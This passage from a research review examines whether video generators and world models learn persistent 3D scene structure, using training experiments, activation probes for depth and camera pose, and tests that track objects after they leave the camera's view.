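| about 13,500 | 0.773 | 0.589 |

Training raised the motion score by 0.303 and the preservation score by only 0.069. Preservation also improved less relative to its room for improvement. Real target photographs score 0.98 for motion and 0.90 for preservation, so training closed 59% of the gap to real photographs for motion and 18% for preservation.

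They conclude that the objective of predicting one view from the previous one is what limits scene preservation, which they think is because it rewards the right viewpoint far more than keeping the objects intact. They point out that preservation still lagged with the full dataset, with the longest training and on single steps, where the model starts from a real photograph with no earlier errors.

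The results support the narrower conclusion that, with this training recipe, the model learned camera motion much faster than scene preservation. Preservation was still improving when training stopped after roughly one pass through the data. Motion gained about 13 times as much as preservation in the first 4,000 updates, but only about twice as much in the remaining updates. Longer training might have narrowed the gap further.

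The preservation score may also understate the improvement. A copy of the starting photograph scores 0.60, so a model that starts moving its camera loses points it used to get for keeping the view unchanged. But a more accurate camera also brings the right objects into view, which raises the score even if the model is no better at drawing them. Comparing outputs with equally accurate camera poses from before and after training would separate these effects.

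The single-step result suggests that accumulated errors are not the whole problem. It also weakens the case for training models on their own outputs, one of the proposed remedies, because that remedy addresses errors that single steps don't have. Preservation improved more on three-step chains (0.108) than on single steps (0.051), although the chains started from a lower score.

In a second experiment with the same kind of training, OmniGen2's preservation score fell from 0.457 to 0.410, and its motion score did not clearly change. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because OmniGen2 had fewer trainable weights and a learning rate 125 times lower. Each version was also trained only once.

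To show that the objective is the cause, researchers would have to change it while keeping the model, data and training time the same. Long and colleagues did not train with a rival objective, and they acknowledge that such comparisons need matched experiments.

A generator's internal format is another possible cause. Most video generators compress frames into codes designed to preserve appearance. *GAE* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaced these codes with ones built from Depth Anything 3's features, which encode depth and camera position. This roughly halved the camera-path error on RealEstate10K videos, with the generator and its training procedure unchanged. The new codes carry over what Depth Anything 3 learned from 3D data, and camera-path error does not measure whether objects persist. Still, the experiment shows that changing the format can improve geometry under a standard generation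 objective.

### Reading geometry from activations

Before the current benchmarks existed, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023) used simple probes to read depth from the activations of a latent diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it. Changing those activations changed the picture, which suggests that the model used the depth information.

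Diffusion models are hard to probe because they spread their computation over many denoising steps, so *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) studies video encoders instead. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) probed diffusion models by adding noise to real videos, running one denoising step and reading the activations of one layer. They found the clearest 3D information in the middle layers.

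The probe received features from four frames and predicted the camera poses, the depth maps and the positions of visible points in one shared coordinate system. On DL3DV, a collection of large and cluttered scenes, the point error was 1.05 with features from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. The error was 1.38 with features from Fast3R, a network trained specifically for 3D reconstruction, and 2.81 with features from DINOv2, which processes each frame separately. Wan had learned from videos without 3D labels, so its lower error is strong evidence that training on video teaches a model a lot about 3D structure.

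*VG3R* (2026) turns a smaller version of Wan 2.1 into a reconstruction model. An existing method for getting depth from Wan places the farthest surfaces at infinity, which bends the reconstructed room. VG3R predicts one correction for the whole clip and adds a component that estimates the cameras. On the ScanNet videos, its camera-path error was 0.035, the same as VGGT's. VG3R received extra training on depth and camera poses, so this result shows what is easy to learn from a video generator's features but doesn't show what the original generator contains in usable form.

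### Why depth in one view is not a shared scene

When the cereal box hides the mug, even a perfect depth map gives the distance to the box and nothing about the mug. A generator could have correct depth in every frame and still give the mug a new colour each time it reappears.

Even for visible surfaces, the depth maps have to fit together. Let $T_i$ be the function that uses the camera pose of view $i$ to place a pixel at its depth in the scene. If pixel $p$ in view $i$ and pixel $q$ in view $j$ show the same point, a shared scene requires

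$$T_i\big(p, D_i(p)\big) = T_j\big(q, D_j(q)\big).$$

Reading $D_i$ from one frame does not test this condition. In experiments by Huang and colleagues on CO3Dv2, a collection of videos filmed around single objects, DINOv2's features gave a lower depth error than those of the video generator CogVideoX (0.209 against 0.231) but a higher error for points in shared coordinates (0.559 against 0.485).

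A successful probe of shared coordinates doesn't establish that a model can keep a scene consistent while generating it. The probe covers only surfaces that appear in the selected frames. Those frames come from a real video, so they are already consistent, and the network only has to detect that consistency. A generator has to create it, often after the relevant surface has left the view.

### Probing for objects out of view

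Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, tested ten models on videos of real walks through indoor scenes. A probe received a model's features for the video so far and a description of an object the camera had passed. It had to give the object's direction from the current camera position.

| Model | Type | Average error in direction |
|---|---|---|
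| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 32.8° |
| VideoMAE | video encoder | 36.5° |
| V-JEPA 2 | video encoder | 45.3° |
| MiniMax-H3 | video generator | 56.0° |
| Wan 2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | video generator | 62.4° |
| DINOv2 | image encoder | 65.4° |
| LingBot-video | video generator | 70.3° |
| CogVideoX | video generator | 70.6° |

A random guess at the direction would be off by 90° on average, though a guess that avoids the visible area would do better. DINOv2 is a more useful comparison because it encodes images, not video. MiniMax-H3 and Wan did somewhat better than DINOv2, and the other two generators did worse. Fast3R's lead may be partly due to its training data, which included some of the test scenes.

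The better a model's features revealed the camera's position, the better they tended to reveal where hidden objects were, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across the ten models. For depth and two other measures of the visible scene, the correlation was at most 0.43. This fits the geometry, because the direction to a hidden object depends on how the camera has moved since the object was last in view.

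These results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' strong result for Wan, because their probe covered visible surfaces and they used a much larger version of the model. They found that the 14-billion-parameter version had a 23% lower point error than the small one Yin and colleagues tested. Running the hidden-object test on the large version would show whether the extra 3D information extends to objects out of view.

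Eight models did worse at locating hidden objects when the video was longer. They may gradually lose information about the objects, but a longer video also ends at a different place, which changes the task. Testing the models on the same object from the same final position after different lengths of video would separate these two explanations.

### A hidden ball that the predictor loses

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found that one part of a model can retain information that another part fails to carry forward. They studied V-JEPA 2, which has an encoder that turns video into features and a predictor that fills in the features of hidden regions. V-JEPA 2 doesn't generate pictures, so the results apply to generators only by analogy.

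The test used pairs of rendered scenes that were identical except in a hidden region, where a moving ball either continued or vanished. It then compared the model's prediction with both versions. In one size of the model, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes at first and in none about 0.27 seconds later. A trace of the ball remained in the features, but it was too weak to change the result.

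In another test, a box closed over the ball. A probe could still read the box's contents from the encoder's features over the next 3.5 seconds, with at least 91% accuracy. When Xie and Alanwar applied the same probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in only 2% of scenes after about half a second, so the prediction did not use information that was available in the model.

Training the predictor for 3,000 steps on simulated containers raised the share of scenes in which it predicted the ball from 5% to 100%. It did not predict a ball in either control condition. The architecture therefore did not make the failure inevitable, and what the model was trained to predict made a large difference.

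The same training also raised accuracy on IntPhys, a test of intuitive physics, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training without containers raised the score too, so the gain does not show that the model learned to keep track of hidden objects.

Generators can have similar limits. Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which generates video piece by piece, kept a stationary hidden object for more than two seconds but lost one inside a moving container. A return test with only static furniture would miss this failure.

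### Learned 3D structure and persistent state

Some researchers conclude from the reconstruction results that video generators learn the 3D structure of scenes. Others emphasise that no part of these models is designed to store a scene. *Programmable World Model* (2026) argues that training to predict pixels rewards plausible frames but does not explicitly require a persistent, structured state. The system it proposes keeps this state in a separate engine and uses the video model only to draw it.

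The survey by Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 papers describing an implemented world model provided a way to query objects or physical parameters while the model runs. Without one, a user who needs to know where a mug is has to search the picture for it. A model with no such interface may still contain this information, since Huang and colleagues recovered a great deal of geometry from models that lack one.

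The two positions are compatible, because a network can be very good at recovering geometry from the frames it receives and still fail to preserve a hidden object's colour until the object reappears. The reconstruction studies support the ability to recover geometry, and the tests with hidden objects show that this ability does not guarantee consistency after an object has been out of view. A model could solve this with an explicit state variable or, in principle, by rebuilding the scene from stored frames whenever it needs it.

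The most direct test would combine a revisit benchmark with probes of the generator's internal state. While a box hides a mug from view, researchers would read the mug's colour from the model's activations or memory, change that stored colour, and let the model continue. If the mug reappeared in the new colour from several viewpoints, the model would be using a stored fact about the scene to draw its views.
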